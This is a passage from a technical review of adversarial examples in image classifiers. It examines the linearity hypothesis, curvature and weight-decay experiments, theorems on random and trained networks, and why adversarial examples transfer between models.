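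Andriushchenko and Flammarion pointed out that CURE's 36.3% was well below the 45.1% they got from FGSM training with a random start. When they trained a network against just two steps of PGD, with a carefully chosen step size, it reached 48.4%. Penalising non-linearity can make a network robust, but it isn't clearly better than well-tuned adversarial training.

Other papers also aim to reduce curvature. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that less curved activation functions largely prevent robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images gradually declines as adversarial training continues. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates an upper limit on a network's curvature from its layers and proposes penalising that limit during training. If no layer can enlarge a change to its input, the limit is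 a sum with one term for each layer. This approach controls steepness and curvature together and can guarantee that changes to an image below a certain size won't alter its classification.

### What weight decay changes

An experiment by Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, seems to support the linearity hypothesis. They trained small ReLU networks on MNIST, using different amounts of weight decay to "weaken the linearity" of the classifier, and attacked the networks with FGSM.

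The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as the attack grew stronger, so no amount of weight decay was consistently best. The confidence curves were clearly separated. Li and colleagues concluded that linearity contributes to confident errors but that their accuracy results didn't show it causes the errors themselves.

But weight decay directly reduces the size of the weights, and therefore usually the model's steepness. It doesn't measure linearity. The logits of softmax regression are exactly linear in the input with any amount of weight decay, yet heavier weight decay more than doubled the distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool the model.

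Shrinking a network's weights can even change its confidence without changing its robustness. If we halve every weight in a two-class ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, each ReLU still switches at the same inputs, so the network bends in the same places. Both logits become eight times smaller, which can reduce confidence from 99.97% to 73%, but every prediction stays the same, including those on adversarial examples. Real weight decay does more than rescale a network, but this effect could explain why Li and colleagues saw a clear difference only in confidence.

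They also replaced the final linear layer and the softmax function with alternatives that don't use linear weights. These networks kept more of their accuracy under FGSM and became less confident as the perturbation grew. But the experiment changed several things at once, and because FGSM is a one-step attack, the results don't show whether the networks would have resisted a stronger one.

### Why a straighter loss can mean a gentler network

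Goodfellow and colleagues' argument is about logits that are nearly linear in the input. CURE and LLR instead make the loss more linear, and the loss can curve even when the logits are linear.

For example, two logistic regression models can both have a margin of 5 on an image even if one has weights ten times smaller, because its bias can compensate for the smaller weights.

| Model | Most an attack can lower the margin | Error in the linear prediction of the loss, γ | Does the attack succeed? |
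|---|---|---|---|
| Large weights | 10 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Small weights | 1 | 0.005 | No |

Both models have linear logits, but γ is about a thousand times larger for the model with steeper logits. If an attack can push the image across the decision boundary, where the loss is much steeper, the gradient at the original image greatly underestimates how much the loss increases. Penalising γ therefore favours the model with smaller weights.

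Qin and colleagues derived a general version of this result. If p is the probability of the correct class, the change in the loss estimated from the gradient can't exceed √(2γ/p), apart from an approximation error. A small γ on a correctly classified image therefore limits steepness too, which helps explain why penalising γ alone could give them robust networks.

GradAlign ignores the gradient's length, so it doesn't reduce the network's steepness. The adversarial training used with it has to do that. Linearity alone doesn't make a classifier robust. Logistic regression, for example, always has a perfect gradient alignment of 1, even when FGSM fools it on 99% of digits.

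Robust deep networks tend to be straighter and flatter around real images, which is consistent with Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that they have fewer linear pieces. These networks still have to be non-linear over longer distances, because a linear model can't be flat near each image and steep between images.

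## What has been proved about linearity and adversarial examples in neural networks?

Mathematicians have proved that a network with random weights is almost certainly so close to linear around a given input that one gradient step changes its prediction, as the linearity hypothesis requires. Trained networks are harder to analyse. The theorems about them cover small networks and artificial data, but they show that training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists.

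### A random network with one hidden layer

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* presents its theorems as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. They concern the function

f(x) = (1/√k) × [a₁ψ(w₁ · x) + … + a_kψ(w_k · x)],

where k is the number of hidden units and ψ is the activation function. The input x has d numbers and a length of √d, so its numbers have a typical size of 1. Each weight vector w has normally distributed entries with a variance of 1/d, which gives it a length of about 1. Each a is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class.

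An untrained network has not learned any correct answers, so an adversarial example here is an input whose distance from x is tiny compared with the length of x, but for which the network's output has the opposite sign to its output at x.

Three estimates show how far away such an input should be:

1. The value w · x is a sum of d random terms with a total variance of 1. Every hidden unit therefore receives a number of ordinary size, however many inputs there are.
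2. The output adds k terms with random signs. They mostly cancel, so their sum grows only as √k, and dividing by √k leaves an output of order 1. With ReLUs, its typical size is √½, or about 0.71.
3. The gradient adds k vectors of length about 1, again with random signs, so the same cancellation leaves a gradient of order 1. With ReLUs, half of the units are off and the length is also about 0.71.

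If the function were linear, a step of length 1 against the gradient would cancel a typical output, and a slightly longer step would reverse its sign. The input has length √d, where d is the number of values in it. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, this length is about 388, so the step is about 0.26% of the input's length.

A single random weighted sum behaves the same way, because random weights are almost at right angles to any given input and so give it a small score.

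### Why the gradient hardly changes

The estimate fails if the gradient changes much along the step. For a smooth activation function, the curvature of f in a direction u of length 1 is

(1/√k) × [a₁(w₁ · u)²ψ″(w₁ · x) + … + a_k(w_k · u)²ψ″(w_k · x)],

where ψ″ is the second derivative of ψ. Each w · u has a size of about 1/√d, so its square is about 1/d. The random signs make the terms cancel as before, and the curvature in any direction chosen in advance is about 1/d.

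The proof also has to cover the most curved direction. There are so many directions in d dimensions that the curvature in the worst of them could be as high as 1/√d, ignoring logarithms. The gradient can then change by at most about R/√d over a distance R. The gradient's length is of order 1, so this change is negligible whenever R is much smaller than √d. The function may be very complicated at distances comparable to √d, but the attack only needs an R of about 1.

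ReLUs need a separate argument because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. A rough calculation shows why these jumps have little effect. With 150,528 inputs, a typical step of length 1 changes the value each unit receives by about 0.0026. Only units that were about this close to zero can switch, and they make up about 0.08% of the total. Together they change the gradient by about 4% of its length. A network with a million hidden units would therefore bend about 800 times along the step and still be nearly linear, which is another reason not to judge linearity by counting linear pieces.

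The theorems come with conditions on the network:

- **Smooth activation functions:** The function must not be constant, and there must be limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes. The width k can be anything from a fixed minimum up to just below exponential in d.
- **ReLUs:** The width must be somewhat larger than d, by a factor of about log² d, and again well below exponential.

Under these conditions, the attack's probability of success can be made as close to 1 as desired by taking a slightly longer step and requiring larger minimum sizes. For ReLU networks, a step along the sum of all the vectors aw would also work. This direction doesn't depend on the input, so the attacker can reuse it.

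### More layers and other activation functions

Daniely and Schacham (2020) began this line of work with *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*. Their result covers networks with any fixed number of layers, provided each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their attack follows the gradient in many small steps and moves the input the same distance, ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

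Their proof relies more on the gradient being large than on the network being nearly linear. It shows that the gradient stays large throughout a small ball around the input, because very few active units switch off there and the remaining weights still pass on every direction. An attacker who keeps moving downhill must therefore flip the sign of the output, even if the gradient changes direction along the way. For a single step to succeed, the gradient must also change little over the length of the step.

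Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in random ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. The layers no longer have to get narrower, but the widest can't be exponentially wider than the narrowest. As in the two-layer case, the proof shows that the gradient barely changes within a fairly large ball around the input.

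They also found that the result requires a limit on depth. If the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but only because it gives practically every input the same answer.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width. Its two-layer result covers any continuous, non-constant activation function whose slope exists and is continuous almost everywhere, and grows no faster than a power of the input. The near-linearity of random networks therefore isn't just a by-product of smooth activation functions.

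Montanari and Wu's proof also requires less linearity than earlier proofs of one-step attacks. The earlier proofs controlled the gradient in every direction around the input, while theirs shows only that the function is nearly linear along the gradient itself. This is enough because changes in the gradient at right angles to the step don't affect a one-step attack.

### Proofs that don't assume linearity

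Shafahi and colleagues' theorem about points spread evenly over a sphere applies regardless of how the classifier works. Theorems of this kind rely on isoperimetry, the relationship between the size of a region and the size of its boundary.

On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, a point's height above the equator is one of d coordinates whose squares sum to 1, so it is typically about 1/√d. In 784 dimensions this is 0.036, so almost the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator. If a classifier is right on the northern half and wrong on the southern half, about 99.7% of points are either misclassified or within 0.1 of a misclassified point.

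The isoperimetric inequality extends this to boundaries of any shape. Among all regions that cover half of the sphere, a hemisphere has the fewest points near it, so a more complicated region of wrong answers has even more points near it. (Shafahi and colleagues' figure of 98.7% is lower because it comes from a looser formula.) Even if the wrong answers cover just 1% of the sphere, at least two-thirds of all points are within 0.1 of a wrong answer.

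In this setting, a flat boundary is best for a defender, because curving it without shrinking the region of wrong answers brings more points close to an error.

These theorems depend on the inputs being spread out, and estimates by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that real photographs aren't spread out enough. Daniely and Schacham also object that such theorems apply to every possible classifier, while adversarial examples are puzzling because people can do the same task without being fooled. They consider it more informative to study cases in which some robust classifier exists.

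Montanari and Wu add that isoperimetry explains why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why they are so easy to find. The inequality guarantees that a misclassified point is nearby but doesn't show where it is. On the sphere, very few directions lead toward it, so an unguided search could take extremely long. FGSM succeeds because the gradient gives a direction that leads there, and near-linearity would explain why the gradient does so.

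### Convolutional networks

The theorems above on random networks assume that every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. Most image classifiers have used convolutional layers instead.

In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) applied isoperimetry to the weights instead of the data. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights in the opposite direction. Random weights have the same distribution after a rotation, so any given input behaves like a randomly rotated one, and the argument about points on a sphere applies to it.

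This proves that adversarial examples exist for random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth, with no upper limit on width. For odd activation functions (ψ(−z) = −ψ(z)), only the first layer has to be random and convolutional. The later layers can compute almost anything, so the proof doesn't rely on linearity. But it doesn't provide an attack. Its d is also the number of values at each input position, and the guarantee is useful only when d is large, whereas a colour photograph has d = 3.

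Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, returned to near-linearity to prove that a single gradient step fools a random convolutional network with probability at least 95%. The step's length is about ‖x‖/√N, essentially the shortest possible, where N is the total number of inputs. Their theorem requires a fixed depth, layers that don't widen too much and a smooth activation function, although they expect similar ideas to work for ReLUs. Ordinary image networks break the width condition at the first layer, where three colour channels typically become dozens.

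### From random weights to trained networks

A random network is the state from which training starts. The theorems therefore show that networks don't have to learn to be fragile.

But as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) point out in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, trained networks aren't random, so results about random networks may not hold for them. Every proof of near-linearity above relies on random signs that cancel. Training makes some of these signs agree instead, because the units' outputs have to combine to give the right answer. That can raise the margin, which helps the defender, or make the gradient steeper, which helps the attacker. The theorems don't establish which effect is stronger.

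The guarantees are also far from covering networks of practical size. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that every layer has at least (Cℓ log D)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D is the largest width and C is a constant. Even with one hidden layer, D = 150,528 and C = 1, this exceeds 10²⁵⁰. Real networks, though much smaller, may well behave as the theorem describes, and experiments with deeper random networks in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* support this. However, the theorem does not apply to trained networks of any width.

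Experiments suggest that the predicted distances are roughly right. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even from odd MNIST digits, with every image scaled to a length of 28. For most images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away, whereas the theory for random networks suggests about one. Szegedy and colleagues fooled AlexNet with changes roughly 1% of the length of a typical image, compared with the 0.26% calculated above. But similar distances don't prove a shared cause. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear during training, and the measurements on trained networks are mixed.

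### A robust network that training doesn't find

Vardi and colleagues studied the networks that training produces. A large network can fit the same training examples in many ways, and gradient descent tends towards some of these solutions more than others. Researchers call this tendency the implicit bias of gradient descent.

For two-layer ReLU networks, earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describes where training leads. Suppose the loss is logistic, the step size is infinitely small and the network has reached the point where it classifies every training example correctly. From then on, the weights keep growing, but their proportions settle. They approach a candidate solution to this problem:

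minimise the sum of the squared weights, subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example.

(A candidate meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, known as the KKT conditions, but may not be the true minimum.)

In a linear classifier, the smallest weights that achieve a margin of 1 also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. Vardi and colleagues showed that this is no longer true with a hidden layer. A version of their example has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 training examples. Each training example has the value 100 at a different input and 0 at all the others. The first 5,000 examples are positive and the rest are negative.

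Two networks fit these data perfectly. Each has one hidden unit per example, adds the outputs of the positive units, and subtracts those of the negative units.

| | Network with thresholds | Network with smaller weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a hidden unit with input z | ReLU(0.02z − 1) | ReLU(0.01z) |
| Output at z = 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at z = 0.02 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Total from 5,000 units at z = 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
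| Shortest change that reaches the boundary | 50 | 1.4 |

In the second network, raising all 5,000 negative inputs by 0.02 cancels a positive example's score of 1. Many tiny changes add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues described. In the first network, changes below 50 don't affect a unit's output, so they can't add up. The second network has smaller weights and biases, so it is the better solution to the problem above. ReLUs make robustness possible here, but keeping the weights small favors the less robust network.

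The general theorem holds for two-layer ReLU networks of any width, under these assumptions:

- Every training example has length √d, and the examples are nearly at right angles to one another.
- There are few enough examples. For random directions, the limit is roughly √d.
- Each class makes up at least a fixed share of the examples.

There is then a robust network whose answers change only under perturbations of length comparable to √d. But for every solution that training can approach, a change of length about √(d/m) is enough to alter the answer on any of the m training examples. The attacker can use the same vector for all of them, adding it to negative examples and subtracting it from positive ones.

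The theorem covers only training examples, and far fewer of them than real datasets contain. Vardi and colleagues therefore trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points with random labels, where the dimension d ranged from 100 to 1,000. A single small perturbation still changed the networks' answers on at least 92% of the examples. With d examples, the size of the perturbation barely changed as the width varied from 100 to 8,000 units.

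### Clusters instead of pixels

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new examples and to larger training sets. The data form k clusters, with several clusters in each class. The cluster centres have length √d and are almost at right angles, and the training set must include examples from every cluster.

Under these assumptions, training leads to a network that classifies new examples accurately, but changing an input by a length of about √(d/k) alters its answer. Another two-layer network would withstand changes of length √d/8. Ignoring constant factors, an attacker needs to move an input by 1/√k of its length, which is a tenth when there are 100 clusters. Adding input dimensions doesn't reduce this fraction by itself, but it allows more clusters, which would reduce it.

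Frei and colleagues explain the fragility by comparing the trained network to a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the positive cluster centres minus the sum of the negative ones. An attacker can move an input slightly along all k centres at once, and the effects add up. The robust network has a separate unit with a threshold for each cluster, so near any example it responds to only one cluster. The trained network also has ReLUs and could do the same, but it remains sensitive to all k directions.

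Of the theorems on trained networks, this one is closest to the linearity hypothesis, with clusters in place of pixels. But the network may behave like a linear classifier because a flat boundary can separate these artificial classes almost perfectly, which is far from true of photographs.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Feature Averaging* how the fragile solution arises. They analysed ordinary gradient descent from small starting weights over a finite time, with cluster centres exactly at right angles. Each hidden unit ends up with weights close to an average of the cluster centres in its class, instead of specialising in one cluster.

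They also proved that more detailed labels solve the problem in this setting. If the network is trained to predict the cluster, not just the class, it learns the clusters separately, and the two-class classifier built from it is as robust as possible. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also found averaging, and finer labels improved robustness. The same data and a similar network can therefore give a fragile or a robust classifier, depending on the labels used in training.

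Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) report in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* that Min and Vidal proved that training on clustered data does lead to robust networks if polynomial ReLUs replace ordinary ones. So the implicit bias of gradient descent doesn't always favour fragile solutions, and a more strongly curved activation function helps in this setting.

Smorodinsky and colleagues found another obstacle, slow convergence, in a network with one input, two hidden units and two training examples, at −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent approaches it, and the limiting network is exactly linear between the two examples. But for almost all starting weights, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps. Halving the distance left after a thousand steps would take about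 a million steps in total.

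## Why does one adversarial example fool many models?

An adversarial example made for one model often fools others, and the models often agree on the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples and offered the linearity hypothesis as the first explanation for it. They argued that extreme non-linearity and overfitting can't readily account for it. If each network had its own small, accidental pockets of wrong answers, there would be no reason to expect two networks to have them in the same places, let alone with the same wrong label.

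On the linear account, whether an adversarial example fools a second model depends on the direction of the change. Suppose an image lies at the same distance from the boundaries of two linear classifiers. The shortest change that fools one classifier also fools the other if it is made 1/cos θ times as long, where θ is the angle between the two sets of weights. At 60°, the change has to be twice as long. For unrelated weights on 784 inputs, it would typically have to be about 28 times as long.

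Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that models have similar weights because neural networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier should be stable, because training on different samples of the same data gives roughly the same weights. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regression models that learned similar weights from different subsets of MNIST 3s and 7s.

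### The first transfer tables

Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for each of their six MNIST models and tested them on the other five. The table gives the percentage of training images that each model misclassified. The numbers after "softmax" are weight decay settings, and the sigmoid networks have two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units.

| Images made for | Size of change | Softmax, 0.0001 | Softmax, 0.01 | Softmax, 1 | Sigmoid, 100 | Sigmoid, 200 | Autoencoder |
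|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Unaltered) | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| (Random noise) | 0.1 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Softmax, 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Softmax, 0.01 | 0.1 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Softmax, 1 | 0.14 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| Sigmoid, 100 | 0.058 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Sigmoid, 200 | 0.065 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
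| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |

(The lightly regularised softmax model made fewer errors with noise than without, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.)

Adversarial examples transferred much more often from the sigmoid networks to this softmax model than in the other direction. The networks' examples fooled the softmax model 29% to 38% of the time, while its examples fooled the networks only 2% to 4% of the time. The changes were about the same size, so size can't explain the difference. The softmax model's higher error rate on unaltered images explains only part of it. If we subtract the 6.7% of images that the model got wrong anyway, the networks' examples still caused 22 to 32 percentage points of extra errors.

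This asymmetry is hard to explain by the networks' resemblance to softmax regression, because the angle between two sets of weights is the same in both directions. One possible reason is that softmax regression fits the digits poorly and so leaves many images close to its boundary, where even a change in a poorly chosen direction can alter their classification. This could be true even if the average distance from the images to the boundary is the same for softmax regression as for the networks.

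But a low transfer rate doesn't prove that two models are unalike. The same softmax model's examples barely affected the other two softmax models, which are also linear and learned from the same images. Those models have more distant boundaries, and each example was changed only just enough to fool the model it was made for. The examples made for softmax regression with a weight decay of 0.01 had larger changes and fooled the sigmoid networks 27% to 36% of the time, while random noise of the same size never fooled them. So changing an image in a direction taken from a linear classifier can fool a network, at least when the change is large enough. We can't tell from the table how much of the effect comes from the larger changes and how much from the smoother weights that regularisation produces.

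### Networks trained on different images

The second experiment used three sigmoid networks. Networks A and B learned from the same 30,000 digits but had different numbers of hidden units. Network C was built like A but learned from the other 30,000 digits. Each network misclassified about 2% of unaltered test digits.

| Made for → tested on | What differs | Error at original size, about 0.06 | Error when enlarged to 0.1 |
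|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | Hidden units | 26.2% | 98% |
| B → A | Hidden units | 6.25% | 96% |
| A → C | Training images | 5.9% | 43% |
| C → A | Training images | 8.2% | 27% |
| B → C | Both | 5.1% | 22% |
| C → B | Both | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | – | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

Enlarging the adversarial changes made them transfer to other models far better. This fits the linear account, in which a longer step makes up for a direction that is poorly aligned with the other model. If the wrong answers formed small pockets, a longer step should often have carried the image through the pocket and out the other side.

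At the larger size, sharing training images mattered much more than having the same number of hidden units. This is harder to reconcile with a reference classifier that hardly depends on the sample. Networks trained on different halves still shared weaknesses, but much of the overlap between A's and B's weaknesses came from the particular 30,000 images they were both trained on.

### Do models choose the same wrong class?

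Goodfellow and colleagues tested their idea by making adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and running them through two models without hidden layers, softmax regression and an RBF network. If the maxout network behaves much like a linear classifier, softmax regression should give the same wrong answers as the maxout network more often than the RBF network does.

| How often the model gave the maxout network's wrong class | Softmax regression | RBF network |
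|---|---|---|
| On all the maxout network's errors | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Only where both models were wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |

A model that agrees with a wrong answer is also wrong, so we can calculate each model's error rate. Softmax regression was wrong on about 65% (54.6/84.6) of the images that fooled the maxout network, and the RBF network was wrong on about 29%. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that this difference in error rates largely explains the gap in the first row.

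Counting only errors that both models make removes the effect of different error rates, but it means the models are compared on different images. The 29% that also fooled the RBF network may include many unclear digits that most models would assign to the same wrong class.

The amount of agreement to expect by chance is also hard to estimate. If errors were spread evenly over nine wrong classes, two unrelated models would agree about 11% of the time. If both gave half of their wrong answers to the same class and spread the rest evenly, they would agree about 28% of the time. Models do predict some classes more often than others. When the maxout network classified pure noise as a digit, it chose "5" in 45.3% of cases.

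The RBF network also agreed with softmax regression 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network has a strong linear component. But the RBF network agreed with the maxout network about as often, and we would see the same pattern if all three models confused the same pairs of digits for reasons unrelated to linearity. A second maxout network would have been a useful control. If it had agreed with the first much more often than softmax regression did, the two maxout networks would have shared something beyond a linear classifier.

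Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that their hypothesis doesn't explain all of the maxout network's mistakes, or all of the mistakes that transfer between models. They claimed only that a significant proportion are consistent with linear behaviour being a major cause.

### How close are the boundaries?

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot, Goodfellow and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. Along an adversarial direction, an MNIST digit was on average 1.64 from a network's boundary in the 2-norm, and a second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 from the first. Their attacks had a length of 5, so they usually crossed both boundaries. Logistic regression's boundary was also close to those of other models, even in directions unrelated to an attack.

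The team then counted how many perpendicular directions could fool a model. If the loss is linear and an attacker can move k times the length of the shortest attack, up to k² perpendicular directions will fool the model. For a fully connected network, they found an average of 44, of which 25 also fooled a second network. For convolutional networks, they found 15, of which only about two also fooled a second network.

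They also tested a change that doesn't depend on any model. They moved each 3 a distance of 4 towards the average 7, and each 7 the same distance towards the average 3.

| Model | Accuracy on normal digits | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The best evidence for a shared linear direction is that changing images along one simple direction harmed all four models. Tramèr and colleagues proved that any accurate quadratic classifier for this task is vulnerable to changes in this direction. But the convolutional network withstood most of these changes, which were large enough to leave a faint "ghost" digit in some images.

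They also built a task in which adversarial examples don't transfer. They added an artefact to each digit by giving two central pixels opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two pixels reveals the class, but no weighted sum of them does, so a linear model ignored the artefact while a quadratic model relied on it. Both models were easy to fool, but neither was fooled by the other's adversarial examples. Without the artefact, more than 60% of adversarial examples had transferred. Two fragile models need to rely on some of the same patterns for the same adversarial examples to fool both.

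### Patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that one adversarial example can fool many models because the models share predictive patterns, though they didn't rule out other causes of adversarial examples. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, and call it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if it no longer does so after the worst allowed change to each image. Training rewards accuracy, so a classifier will use non-robust features even if people can't see them. Different models trained on similar data will learn many of the same ones, so an attack that reverses a shared feature can fool them all.

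To test this, they trained a network on images that all looked mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They changed each training image slightly so that this network gave it a chosen wrong class. The change had a 2-norm of at most 0.5, or about 2 of the 255 steps per value.
3. They relabelled the image with the wrong class. A picture of a cat, for example, might now have the label "deer".
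4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

The new network did far better than chance on real images. If the changes had exploited only the first network's quirks, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real images. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Labels used in training | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
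|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Wrong class fixed for each true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row shows the stricter test. If every cat in the training data is labeled "deer", a network that learns what cats look like will mistake real cats for deer. On CIFAR-10, the new network made this kind of mistake only 16.2% of the time, so it had relied more on the invisible changes than on the visible objects.

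Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on examples made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these examples were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This links transfer to shared features, though the result is based on only five designs.

### Objections to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, asked whether the altered images contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. A linear classifier that used only ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the randomly labelled images, so some of the success in that version came from such traces. In the stricter version, with fixed labels, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, so the objection does not apply there.

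*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the experiment works without adversarial changes. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace explained this as distillation, in which a model's answers, even its errors, carry information about what it has learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who ran the original experiment, replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this supports their view, because a new model can learn to classify real images from the old one's errors only if those errors reflect features that work on real images.

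*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) made adversarial examples that don't transfer. The attack pushed one CIFAR-10 network towards a wrong class while keeping ten other networks' predictions correct.

| Max-norm attack, 8/255 | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it was made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Gets the same wrong class from a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
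| Accuracy on normal images after training on the examples | 23.7% | 2.5% |

A network can therefore have faults very close to its images that other networks don't share, much as the 2013 paper suggested, though not necessarily in tiny pockets. But ordinary attacks tend to find the shared faults. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that both kinds exist. They pointed out that a new network trained on the examples that didn't transfer learned nothing useful, as their account predicts.

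Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are. They made two sets of small ImageNet pictures, one containing only non-robust features and the other only robust ones. With ordinary training on labelled images, the non-robust set gave 64.5% of the accuracy of normal pictures, and the robust set gave 88.0%. With contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same, the figures were 7.4% and 77.5%. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit a particular way of training.

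### Why shared features don't settle the dispute

A linear model can also use non-robust features. Suppose a classifier has two inputs. In one class, the first input averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the other class, the averages are −1 and −0.01. The classifier can reach 84% accuracy with either input alone and 92% with both. The most accurate linear classifier weights each input by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 100.

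Using the second input costs almost all of the classifier's robustness. With only the first, an attacker has to move an average example by 1 to reach the boundary. With both, 0.02 is enough. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula for this. Under a 2-norm attack, a linear feature's usefulness falls by

ε × (length of the weights) / (standard deviation of the weighted sum).

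Both inputs start with a usefulness of 0.71. With ε = 0.02, the first drops to 0.69 and the second to −0.71, so the second now points to the wrong class.

Any linear classifiers trained on enough of these data will learn similar weights, so adversarial examples will transfer between them, as Goodfellow and colleagues expected. Tanay and Griffin would call this boundary tilting that improves accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues, however, attribute the cause to the data rather than the model's linearity.

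The artefact that Tramèr and colleagues added to their digits shows that a shared feature can be non-linear too. The product of the two pixels predicts the class perfectly, and a small change can reverse it. Two quadratic models that rely on this product would share adversarial examples that don't affect a linear model. Transfer is therefore strong evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in purely accidental pockets, but it isn't strong evidence for linearity. It requires models to respond to the same fragile patterns, but the response can be linear or non-linear.

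Ilyas and colleagues also argued that linearity can't fully explain adversarial examples, because changing the training data can make an ordinarily trained network more robust. They altered the CIFAR-10 training images to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was 48.2% accurate under adversarial changes of length 0.25, compared with 4.5% for one trained on the original images. But this robustness is limited, since accuracy was only 3.5% when Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a stronger attack and a max-norm limit of 4/255.

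### What predicts transfer?

Targeted adversarial examples are made to cause a particular wrong answer, while untargeted ones can cause any wrong answer. If networks shared a linear classifier, both kinds should transfer between them about equally well. The survey *Adversarial Examples* describes ImageNet experiments in which untargeted examples transferred much better. Models often misclassify the same example but assign it to different classes, which weakens Goodfellow and colleagues' argument for a shared classifier, which they based on MNIST.

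*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) studied single changes that fool a model on many images. These universal perturbations transferred much less well than changes made for individual images, both to a network of the same design and to a different one. If the networks behaved like linear classifiers, universal perturbations should have transferred especially well, because a linear classifier has the same weak direction for every image of a class. Much of the weakness that networks share seems to depend on the image, which could happen in a function that is linear only over short distances.

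Whether an adversarial example fools other models also depends on the attack that made it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) suggests that attacks that most reliably fool the network they were computed on may transfer worst. Single-step FGSM fooled that network least often, while a multi-step attack fooled it more than 99% of the time. One explanation is that the first gradient mostly captures weaknesses that models share, while later steps fit the details of one network.

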